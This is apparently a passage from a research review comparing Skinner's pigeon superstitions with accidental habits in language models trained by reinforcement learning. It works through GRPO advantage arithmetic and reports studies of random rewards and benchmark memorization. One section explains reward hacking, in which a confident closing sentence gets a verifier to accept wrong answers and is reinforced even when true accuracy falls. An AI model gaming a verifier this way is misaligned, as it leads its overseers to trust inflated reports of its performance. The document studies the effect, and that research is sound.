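People can also believe that they control something without developing a fixed habit. In an experiment by Aeschleman and colleagues, participants tried either to keep the word "good" on a screen or to stop the word "bad" from appearing, although nothing they did affected either word. Participants who were trying to prevent "bad" and rarely or never saw it were the most confident that they had found a way to control the word. When a bad outcome is rare, people have few chances to discover that a precaution does nothing. But as Ingvarsson and Fernandez point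 out, the experiment measured people's reports of their control, so it provides little evidence about whether reward had strengthened particular actions.

Therapists provide a larger practical test when they try to reduce self-injury and other harmful behavior by giving a person attention, food or breaks on a timer, regardless of what the person does. If accidental pairing readily created habits, this treatment should often strengthen the harmful behavior, since some rewards will happen to follow it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite an analysis that pooled many individual cases and found a large reduction instead, with an effect size of −1.58. They also find occasional signs of accidental strengthening. In one experiment, three of nine college students temporarily responded more under free rewards, but the effect did not recur when the same students went through those conditions again.

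One reason may be that a reward can follow a behavior closely without depending on it. If food is just as likely when an animal does nothing, the behavior brings no advantage, however often food follows it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite experiments in which this arrangement weakened behavior that had earned rewards. These results suggest that learners respond to whether a behavior makes a reward more likely, as well as to how soon the reward follows, which was the basis of Skinner's account.

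### The gambler's near miss

Gambling researchers use "near miss" to mean a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine. The player has not come close to succeeding at anything. The next spin is no more likely to win, and the display doesn't show how to play better. The answer 118, by contrast, rests on a factorization that the model can use again.

Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost winning encourages people to keep playing slot machines, and many researchers and clinicians accepted this. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2020), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed the evidence and found it inconsistent. They then tested whether pigeons and people kept responding longer after wins stopped if they had seen near misses rather than losses that looked nothing like a win. They found no such effect in either species. Gambling research therefore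 only weakly supports the idea that near misses entrench behavior, and even a solid effect would concern persistence at a game of chance, where there is no skill to learn.

### Accidental pairing or an existing repertoire?

Useless habits have two rival explanations, which lead to different predictions. One is accidental pairing, in which a reward strengthens whatever behavior happened to come before it. The other is that the reward and the setting bring out behavior the learner was already disposed to produce.

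| Question | Accidental pairing | Existing repertoire |
|---|---|---|
| Do similar learners develop the same habit? | Often not, because early luck differs | Usually, because they start with similar tendencies |
| What happens if the reward stops and later returns? | A different habit may take over | The same habit should return |
| What changes the form of the habit? | Which behavior comes just before the reward | The setting, the type of reward and the learner's background |
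| What if the habit starts to cost rewards? | It should fade | It may persist, or give way to another familiar behavior |

The pigeon evidence mostly suggests that the birds' behavior came from their existing repertoire, but existing tendencies and accidental reward can work together. Eldridge and colleagues' birds moved toward a spot because of past rewards, then behaved near the feeder as untrained pigeons do. The people who pressed a useless button may have been inclined to try both buttons from the start, and accidental pairing with reward may then have maintained the habit.

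Researchers can test the same predictions more easily on language models than on pigeons, because they can start many training runs from the same model. Runs that differ only in which rollouts the model samples should often develop different odd habits if accidental pairing is the main cause, but the same habits if training mostly amplifies behaviors the model already had. Experiments that reward models at random are one way to test this.

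## How can a training update reinforce a habit that did no work?

The trainer of a language model chooses the formula that turns a reward into a change in behavior, so one can calculate when a behavior paired with a reward by accident should become a habit. Nobody knows exactly what the equivalent rule is for a pigeon rewarded with a few seconds of grain.

### One advantage for every token

The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per token. For a group of G rollouts of the same prompt, the basic update, called a policy gradient, is

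change in parameters = (η / G) × Σᵢ [ Aᵢ × Σₜ ∇ log π(oᵢₜ) ].

Here oᵢₜ is token t of rollout i, and π(oᵢₜ) is the probability the model gave that token given the preceding text. The gradient ∇ log π(oᵢₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The learning rate η sets the step size.

The advantage Aᵢ is the same for every token in rollout i, so a stray phrase gets as much credit as the factorization. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also describes a version with process rewards. In that version, a token's advantage depends only on the steps still to come, so different tokens can receive different credit.

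### How GRPO computes the advantage

Besides subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

In a group of eight rollouts where seven earn nothing and one near miss earns 0.2, the mean reward is 0.025. The near miss is 0.175 above the mean, and each failure is 0.025 below it. The standard deviation is √((0.175² + 7 × 0.025²)/8) = 0.066, so the near miss gets an advantage of 0.175/0.066 = 2.65.

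A lone full success would get exactly the same. If the one rewarded rollout earns c, it lies 7c/8 above the mean, and the standard deviation is c√7/8. Dividing one by the other cancels c and leaves √7, or 2.65. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, get 2.47.)

| Rewards in the group | Near miss | Full success | Near miss, no division | Full success, no division |
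|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 0.2, seven 0 | 2.65 | – | 0.175 | – |
| One 1, seven 0 | – | 2.65 | – | 0.875 |
| One 1, one 0.2, six 0 | 0.15 | 2.59 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Two 1, one 0.2, five 0 | −0.18 | 1.71 | −0.075 | 0.725 |

GRPO reinforces a near miss at full strength whenever it is the best rollout in its group, even if the trainer gave it a credit of only 0.2 to encourage it gently. The size of the credit begins to matter once a full success appears. In a group of eight with one success, a near miss with a credit of 0.2 is barely above average. With two successes it falls below, so the update makes it less likely. If the other seven rollouts contain k full successes and no other credit, the update favors the near miss only when its credit exceeds k/7. A credit of 0.6 for the answer 118 keeps reinforcing that answer until five of the other seven rollouts reach 117. This is a kind of automatic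 shaping, in which near misses stop being reinforced as successes become common, and stop sooner if their credit is smaller.

The division also magnifies meaningless differences. If a model acting as judge scores seven rollouts at 0.50 and the eighth at 0.51, the eighth and every habit in it also get an advantage of 2.65. Without the division, that advantage would be less than 0.01.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving out the division for a related reason. The division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, because their rewards vary least. Without it, a lone near miss worth 0.2 gets one fifth of the push that a lone success gets, which is probably what the trainer intended.

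### On average, a useless habit gets no push

One advantage covers the whole rollout, so a successful rollout makes all of its phrases more likely, whether or not they helped. Unsuccessful rollouts can contain the same phrases and make them less likely, so a phrase in a successful rollout doesn't necessarily become more common overall.

Suppose one of eight rollouts succeeds, so it has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. Two of the eight happen to contain an odd phrase that has no effect on success. A quarter of the time, the successful rollout is one of those two, and their advantages add up to 2.65 − 0.38 = 2.27. The other three quarters of the time, both have failed, and the total is −0.76. A quarter of 2.27 equals three quarters of 0.76, apart from rounding, so the phrase gains nothing on average.

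The general result follows from a small model of one habit. Let the model use the habit with probability q, and let a single adjustable number z control it, with q = 1/(1 + e^−z). The rest of the model's behavior stays fixed. A rollout with the habit changes z in proportion to its advantage times (1 − q). A rollout without the habit changes z in proportion to its advantage times −q. Rollouts with the habit make up a share q of the total, so the average change in z is proportional to

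q(1 − q)A₁ − (1 − q)qA₀ = q(1 − q)(A₁ − A₀),

where A₁ and A₀ are the average advantages with and without the habit. Subtracting the same baseline from every reward does not affect the difference between them. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average push on the habit is therefore

q(1 − q) × (expected reward with the habit − expected reward without it).

(The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, which shrinks the push by a factor of 7/8 in a group of eight but does not change its direction.)

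If the habit is unrelated to reward, the difference and the average push are both zero. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because the habit is also unrelated to the divided advantages.

GRPO has a protection that is missing from Skinner's account of his pigeons. A reward strengthens behavior only to the extent that it exceeds what other rollouts of the same prompt received, so rewards given regardless of behavior can affect a model only if they vary among those rollouts.

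The factor q(1 − q) also affects how fast a habit changes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for the choice between good and bad answers, and shows that the probability itself changes in proportion to the square of this factor. For equal differences in reward, a habit that appears in half of all rollouts therefore changes over 600 times as fast as one that appears in 1 in 100. Even a highly rewarded behavior can take a very long time to grow if the model almost never produces it.

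### Luck

Although the average change is zero, each group still makes the useless phrase more or less likely, and these changes add up to a random walk. In the small model above, with GRPO's division, the typical change in z from one group is η√(q(1 − q)/G), and the typical distance from the start after N groups is √N times as large.

With eight rollouts per group and a habit used half the time, the typical change is about 0.18η after one group and 1.8η after 100 groups. A useful habit whose rollouts have an average advantage 0.1 higher than the others gains a steady 0.025η per group, or 2.5η after 100 groups. By then, a useless habit may well have grown as much as a useful one. After 10,000 groups, if both habits were still used about half the time, the typical change from luck would be about 18η, far below the useful habit's gain of 250η. Accidental habits should therefore be most noticeable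 in short training runs, with small groups, and on types of prompt that the model seldom sees.

Rad and colleagues compare this process to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is when it neither helps nor harms its carriers. A habit's frequency fluctuates less as it approaches 0% or 100% of rollouts, so a habit that drifts to either extreme tends to stay there. Because a model's text contains a huge number of small choices, the frequencies of some should end up far from where they started by chance alone.

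Clay and colleagues note that a model samples its more probable responses more often, so these collect more rewards by chance. In the calculation above they collect more accidental penalties too, and the two cancel. But that depends on one number controlling the habit in every rollout. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyze a case where the cancellation fails. In their model, each complete solution has its own adjustable number. Two solutions π₁ and π₂ are equally correct, so they have the same positive advantage A⁺, and the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio after K rollouts is

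η × A⁺ × K × (π₁ − π₂).

If the first solution is more common, this value is positive and the solution's lead grows. The model samples the common solution more often, each sample raises that solution's number, and nothing lowers it. In the single-habit model, successes without the habit would have counteracted successes with it.

Lochab and colleagues checked this in a simulation with a small set of possible outputs, three of them correct. Training concentrated on whichever correct output started out most likely. If they started out equally likely, sampling noise broke the tie, and training amplified the one that had come up most often until it displaced the others. Schwartz's pigeons similarly settled on one of 70 equally good orders of pecks. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that a model trained using GRPO without the penalty for straying from the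 starting model also eventually settles on a single correct option.

A real language model chooses one token at a time, as in the single-habit model, but the parameters behind each choice also affect many others, so neither picture fits exactly. Still, concentration on a few solutions seems to happen in practice and to hurt performance. Lochab and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, adding a penalty for favoring some correct solutions over others. On the 2024 AIME, the penalty raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points over ordinary training, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed competitive.

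Settling on one of several equally good correct solutions is harmless in itself, but the model also adopts that solution's style. If the solution happens to include a verbal tic, the tic becomes standard too.

### Habits that rise with something useful

A phrase can also become more common because training reinforces whatever leads the model to write it. Suppose the model writes "a clean split" in 70% of rollouts where it has just factored the equation and in 10% of the others, though the phrase doesn't help it reach the answer. If training raises factoring from 10% of rollouts to 80%, the phrase goes from 16% of rollouts to 58%. Training doesn't, on average, reinforce the choice to write the phrase, because the phrase doesn't affect the reward once the model has factored the equation.

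A problem's difficulty can also act as a common cause. Suppose a model writes "clearly" in 80% of its rollouts on an easy problem and 20% on a hard one. Whether or not it uses the word, it succeeds 90% of the time on the easy problem and 10% on the hard one. If it attempts both equally often, rollouts with "clearly" succeed 74% of the time and those without it 26%. GRPO avoids this confound because it compares rollouts of the same prompt, and within each prompt the word is unrelated to success. But a researcher who pools the training records might wrongly conclude that the model was being rewarded for writing "clearly". The word may still become more common if training leads the model to treat more problems as easy.

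An odd phrase that looks pointless still helps to earn the reward if it comes before the decisive step and makes the model more likely to take that step. The model continues from its own text, so an opening remark can steer what follows.

### Spillover between outputs

The calculations so far treat a habit as separate from the rest of the model. In practice, an update that makes one output more likely also changes the probability of similar outputs. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a formula for this in a simplified model with a single prompt, where a list of numerical features describes each output. The score that determines the probability of output y changes at the rate

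π(y)A(y)‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z)A(z)⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all other outputs z. The first term is the output's own contribution, its probability times its advantage times the squared length of its feature list φ(y). The second adds up the contributions of all the others, each weighted by ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩, a measure of how far its features overlap with those of y.

Suppose a poor output y has probability 0.01 and advantage −0.2, and a similar but good output z has probability 0.3 and advantage 0.5. If the squared length is 1 and the overlap is 0.5, y contributes −0.002 to its own score and z contributes +0.075, so y's score rises because y resembles z.

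Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw spillover between rules in their tool-switching puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time, unless the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. In one run, the model never tried switching tools on one of the nine puzzle rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Success on the other rules had taught it a general skill, which would explain why in most runs the model learned to switch on all nine rules or on none.

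Spillover helped in that case because the behavior that carried over was useful. But the update has no separate mechanism for useful behavior, so a phrase that just happened to appear in rewarded answers to one kind of problem could also spread to answers to another kind.

### What outcome rewards reinforced

The same study is a good test of whether training reinforces whatever usually accompanies reward. The model used the key in most of the rewarded games. If accidental pairing had a strong effect, training should have made the model keep using the key.

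Training did not reinforce the useless habit, provided that the model already switched fairly often. When a lock has changed in 5% of puzzles, one failure of the key raises the probability of a changed lock to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%. Switching to the hammer is better when that probability is above about 44%, so a good player tries the key twice and then switches. Before reinforcement learning, models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, close to the probabilities that the lock had changed. After training, they chose it 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. The update moved models toward the better choice in both cases, as the drift formula predicts.

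The result was different when the training text had shown a well-timed switch so rarely that no run learned to switch within the normal training budget. Training then reduced the model's small tendency to switch by a quarter to a half. The key kept earning genuine rewards because it usually worked, while the model switched to the hammer too rarely for it to earn many. The familiar action crowded out a better one because the better one was so rarely tried.

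Chance decided many of the runs in between. The same starting model could learn to switch with one group size and fail with another. Larger groups did worse on the same total number of attempts: 9 of 10 runs learned to switch in groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did in groups of 256. The drift formula would not predict this, because the average push per attempt barely depends on group size. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain it by the number of groups that contain a win. They think a second win in the same group adds little because the group already pushes the model toward the hammer. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, which creates new groups without new problems, raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to 10 of 10. When the advantage was divided by the standard deviation, learning required about one and a half times as many winning groups.

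These models were tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and their language had 108 words. But the experiment shows that training can separate a useful action from a merely familiar one, and that runs can still reach opposite results by chance. It also suggests that, apart from spillover, accidental reward can only reinforce habits the model already has, because a phrase the model never writes cannot appear in a winning rollout.

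### A bias toward long wrong answers

Some useless habits come from the arithmetic of the update. The original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token's weight is the rollout's advantage, Aᵢ, divided by the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that this favors short responses among correct ones and long responses among wrong ones.

Suppose the model has made a mistake partway through a rollout, so its expected advantage is −0.5. If it stops at 100 tokens, each token gets a weight of −0.005. If it rambles on to 200 tokens and is still wrong, each gets −0.0025, because the same penalty is spread over twice as many tokens. The update discourages the decision to ramble half as much as the decision to stop, so rambling becomes relatively more likely even though it earns no extra reward.

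To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, once with ordinary GRPO and once with a version called Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. When the improvement slowed, they kept growing under ordinary GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on test problems, with no loss of accuracy. A similar comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias caused some of the growth in length that many people had taken as a sign that models were learning to reflect on their work. They also found the division by length in five popular programs for PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't include it.

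Because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from the division by length. Other papers offer consistent but inconclusive evidence. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, as one would expect if the bias comes from spreading the penalty for a wrong response over its tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones in a small model trained with GRPO, but hard problems could cause both the length and the errors.

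*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and incorrect rollouts roughly balance, and that it matters more in GSPO, a later variant. The contributions do balance for a habit of padding every response, since the advantages in a group add up to zero and the padding is as common in good rollouts as in bad ones. They don't balance when the model can tell that a rollout is going badly. The bias should therefore teach a model to ramble mainly when it is probably wrong, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that removing the bias made wrong answers shorter.

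Clipping may also bias training. It limits how far one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability, which can favor tokens the model already prefers.

### When the verifier's errors depend on the habit

Verifier errors matter for useless habits only if they change the difference in expected reward. Let p be the true success rate, t the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts (the true positive rate), and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts (the false positive rate). The expected reward is

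tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

If the errors are random, t and f are the same with and without the habit. A habit that changes the true success rate from p₀ to p₁ then changes the expected reward by (t − f)(p₁ − p₀). With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a habit that raises true success by 10 percentage points raises the measured reward by only 7. A useless habit leaves true success unchanged, so on average it is still not reinforced. Gupta and Joshi note that scaling by t − f is exact when the trainer only subtracts the mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. If f is larger than t, the sign flips and training makes the model worse, which Rad and colleagues confirmed by deliberately corrupting the rewards while training a model to write programs.

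Random verifier errors add noise. If the model can't solve a problem at all and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, about 15% of groups of eight will contain at least one accepted answer. If there is exactly one, every phrase in it gets an advantage of 2.65, as it would if the answer were correct. Each such update strengthens habits by accident, but later accidents are as likely to weaken those habits as to strengthen them.

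Systematic errors can push a habit in one direction. Suppose that the habit leaves true success unchanged at p but raises the false positive rate from f₀ to f₁. The true positive terms cancel, and the difference in expected reward is

(1 − p)(f₁ − f₀).

A habit that makes the grader accept more wrong answers adds the most reward when the model mostly fails, because only wrong answers can be falsely accepted. Suppose a confident closing sentence raises the false positive rate from 0.02 to 0.10. At a success rate of 0.1, it adds 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072 to the expected reward. At a success rate of 0.9, it adds 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, one ninth as much. Using the sentence is reward hacking, because it helps to earn the reward by getting wrong answers accepted.

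Training can reinforce the habit even if it lowers the model's true success rate. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer, along with 2% of wrong answers without the sentence and 10% with it. If a model truly succeeds 10% of the time without the sentence, its average reward is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118. With the sentence, its average reward would be the same at a true success rate of only 2%, since 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.118. Training would therefore favor the sentence even if it eliminated three quarters of the model's true successes. For a model that succeeds 90% of the time, training would stop favoring the sentence if it lowered the true success rate by even one percentage point.

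How fast such a habit grows also depends on how often the model already uses it, through the factor q(1 − q). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* found in experiments that the outcome depended mainly on how common the triggering behavior was at the start and on whether outputs containing it were truly better or worse than average. A habit that makes the verifier accept wrong answers is most likely to take hold early in training and on the hardest problems. As the model improves, the push toward the habit weakens but doesn't reverse, so getting better at the task will not by itself remove a harmless trick the model learned when it performed poorly.

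## What do language models learn from random rewards?

Rewarding a language model at random is the closest equivalent to feeding a pigeon regardless of what it does. The trainer flips a coin to decide whether to reward each rollout, so any habit that becomes more common as a result had no effect on the reward.

The comparison with Skinner's pigeons has limits. When a coin flip decides the reward, GRPO also makes the losing rollouts less likely, and nothing comparable happened to the pigeons. GRPO credits the whole rollout, whereas food mainly reinforced what a pigeon did just before the food came.

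In the best-known experiment, random rewards made one existing habit much more common, and test scores rose with it. This is unexpected if the average effect of random rewards on a useless habit is zero, because habits should then become more or less common with no preferred direction.

### Coin flips that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model. They compared five ways of assigning a reward of 0 or 1, and tested the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

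| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues rewarded the wrong answers that the starting model gave most often. They suggest that many of these answers were close to correct, so the reward still reinforced mostly sound reasoning. For example, if the correct answer were 117, the model might be rewarded for answering 118 but not for answering 117.

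The gain from coin-flip rewards is harder to explain. Most of the rewarded rollouts were correct, but that doesn't explain it, because most of the penalized rollouts were correct too. Reward probabilities of 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1% all eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, although at 0.1% only about one in 63 groups of 16 rollouts contains any reward. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected.

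In two other model families, Llama and OLMo 2, random rewards brought little improvement and sometimes made models worse, although correct rewards helped.

### Code that nobody ran

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves math problems by writing a Python program and predicting its output without running it. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained such code, and those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of responses containing code to as much as 95.6%.

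After 150 steps of training with random rewards, the model's accuracy had risen by 15.6 points. About four fifths of the net gain came from problems it had first attempted in ordinary language and now attempted in code. On problems where it used code both before and after training, accuracy fell by about three points, so the model was using code more often without getting better at it.

Shao and colleagues also induced the habit without training. When they forced each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

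Writing code did not cause the random reward, but it helped this model with the task. Training therefore amplified a useful habit rather than a superstition or reward hacking, though the reward did not depend on the habit's usefulness. The same amplification could make another model less accurate. One version of OLMo 2 already wrote code in 98% of its responses, but it was right 21% of the time with code, compared with 40% without.

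### How clipping could turn noise into a direction

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, the limit on how far one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability. In their experiments, the model wrote 1,024 rollouts at a time, and the trainer split them into eight portions and made one update with each. After the first update, the model differed slightly from the one that had written the rollouts.

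For each token, the trainer divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it. If a rollout has a positive advantage, the trainer stops raising a token's probability once this ratio exceeds 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the trainer stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8.

With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average as long as R stays between these limits. Above 1.2, the upward pushes disappear and the downward ones remain. Below 0.8, the reverse happens. The average push on R is therefore

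+μ if R < 0.8,  0 if 0.8 ≤ R ≤ 1.2,  −μ if R > 1.2,

where μ is half the average size of the advantage.

Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. A token that starts with a probability above about 0.83 can never exceed the upper limit. At 0.85, for example, it would have to reach 1.02. Its probability can therefore rise freely, but if it falls below 0.68, clipping pushes it upward. Clipping pushes a token that starts at 0.02 downward as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Clipping should therefore favor whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code.

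When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, and the average probability of its tokens stopped rising. This supports their explanation, but the test was noisy. Results varied widely between runs when they deleted clipping from the training code, and some runs still improved a lot by chance. Accuracy was more stable when they instead changed the batch sizes so that clipping never took effect, but those runs made only an eighth as many updates.

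Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but in a February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate an upper bound on the bias from clipping and conclude that the bias is too small to teach the model anything useful. They agree that clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but find that predictability alone does not improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models, which Shao and colleagues did not find, and cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not help consistently and sometimes made performance worse.

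Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. Clipping may well explain why random rewards make a model favor the outputs it already tended to produce, but it doesn't explain why that would raise the model's test scores.

### Had the model seen the test?

One possibility is that the model had memorized many of the answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models only the beginning of each MATH-500 problem. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The missing part was the condition that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. A Qwen model completed the question word for word and correctly answered 7, while a Llama model wrote a different question.

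Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, released in 2025, neither model completed any problems. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen's pre-training data included many of the MATH-500 problems.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. The answers had many decimal places, so exact matches were rare, and the researchers used a reward that rose as the model's answer approached the correct one. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability.

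These experiments show that memorization could account for much of the gain on MATH-500, but it may not be the only explanation. The new problems also differed from MATH-500 in requiring long chains of arithmetic, which the model did poorly at, so there may have been less existing skill for random rewards to bring out.

The starting score may also have been misleadingly low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better on MATH-500 without the standard chat format, and that training with random rewards mostly brought it up to the level it could already reach without that format. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post about the original experiments, adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt improved the model's performance by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious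 Rewards*, and found that most had underestimated how well the models performed before training.

Shao and colleagues' own results on newer problems also support this conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

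The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include spurious rewards, such as random ones, as a control when testing new training methods. A method that does no better than random rewards has probably taught the model little.

### Gains without memorized problems

Random rewards have also helped on tests that models had apparently not seen, so memorization can't be the whole explanation. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that random rewards help when a model is already good at the task. They measure how good it is by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. They trained two models with correct and random rewards and tested them on mathematics and logic problems, including Operation, a set of problems that should depend little on prior knowledge.

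| Model and test | Before training | Random reward | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |

Neither model could complete any of the Operation problems from a partial prompt, yet both improved on them with random rewards. The Llama model improved even though it got worse at mathematics, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. Correct rewards worked better than random ones in every row of the table.

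A model's score on a task before training does not reliably predict whether random rewards will help, though. Qwen2.5-7B initially scored higher on BBH than on Operation, but random rewards lowered its BBH score and nearly doubled its Operation score. *Mirage or Method?* uses repeated attempts to class BBH as a weak area for the model. This suggests that a single-attempt score can miss ability that training, or perhaps just a better prompt, could bring out.

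### Narrow and broad training

The choice of training prompts also matters. Clay and colleagues gave each rollout a random reward between 0 and 1 and compared narrow training on 100 mathematics prompts with broad training on 10,000 prompts. They tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

Narrow training improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics scores, as in the original experiment. After broad training on prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, the model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

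OLMo 3 did worse. Under narrow training, its entropy fell slightly, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, dropped from 86% to about 32% in 400 steps. Its scores fell only slightly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (from about 65% to 62%), and IFEval, a test of instruction following (from about 79% to 77%). Under broad training, entropy jumped after about 400 steps, and performance on all three tests collapsed.

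Random pushes can raise entropy even when they are equally likely to go up or down. Suppose a model picks a token 98% of the time, and a random push raises or lowers z, the adjustable number that sets this probability, by 1. The probability becomes either 99.3% or 94.7%, which averages 97.0%. A trained model picks many of its tokens with probability close to 100%, so random pushes tend to lower those probabilities.

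This may explain what happened under broad training, but not the slight fall in entropy under narrow training. Clay and colleagues attribute that fall to repetition, which drives the model toward the answers it already favors. Clipping is probably not responsible, because the rollouts in the OLMo training always came from the current version of the model. But the comparison doesn't isolate repetition, since the narrow set had both fewer prompts and a narrower range of subjects. Shao and colleagues got their gains with a much larger set of problems, all in mathematics, so training on a single subject may matter more than training on few prompts.

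Clay and colleagues conclude that narrow training helps a model if its favored answers are good and harms it if they are bad. But OLMo 3 answered 86% of the GSM8K problems correctly before training, so if random rewards had only made its usual answers more common, its score should have risen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a much lower score on MATH-500, yet improved. A better explanation may be that Qwen could still improve by writing code more often or adapting to the test format, while OLMo 3 was already close to its best and had more to lose from noise.

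In the experiments where random rewards helped, they mostly made models do more of something they could already do. Similarly, Skinner's critics found that pigeons' rituals came largely from their natural feeding behavior. But random rewards can also damage a model's existing abilities, while free food did no comparable harm to the pigeons.

### Do different runs learn different habits?

If accidental pairing with rewards creates odd habits, those habits should differ between runs from the same model. None of these language model experiments tested this. They measured accuracy, entropy and the use of code, but not new verbal tics or how those differed between runs.

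The available evidence is indirect. With clipping on, Shao and colleagues' runs all reached similarly high accuracy at different reward probabilities, which suggests that the model's existing tendencies mattered more than luck. When clipping was removed, accuracy varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed (the starting point for the program's random choices). Luck can therefore affect a run's accuracy, but these results don't show that it gives models different habits.

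The closest example comes from video games. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained five agents from different random starting points on a game called Invest. An agent could give three points to a banker, who disappeared and returned 30 time steps later with five. All five agents learned to invest and then run to the far right side of the screen to wait. Some always went to the top corner and others to the bottom. Running there had no effect on the banker's return, and the agents earned fewer points than they could have by waiting nearby and reinvesting sooner.

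Bontrager and colleagues compare this to Skinner's pigeons. They suggest that each agent happened to be in its corner when an early payment arrived and had little pressure to change afterward. But the payment depended on the investment, so the better comparison is with people who pressed a useless button along with a useful one. Unlike GRPO, the training method could also give different credit to different moments in the game.

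Accidental pairing explains which corner each agent chose better than it explains why all five learned to run to a corner. The run took about as long as the banker's absence, and Bontrager and colleagues think the agents may have used their position to predict when the payment would arrive. If so, the run was useful for timing, and only the choice between top and bottom was arbitrary.

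## When does partial credit for outcomes speed learning, and when does it stall it?

Partial credit, unlike random rewards, carries information about the task because a rollout that gets further earns more. In one experiment, it took a model from rarely solving a problem to nearly always solving it. In others, models learned to collect the partial credit but made no further progress.

### Credit for milestones on one problem

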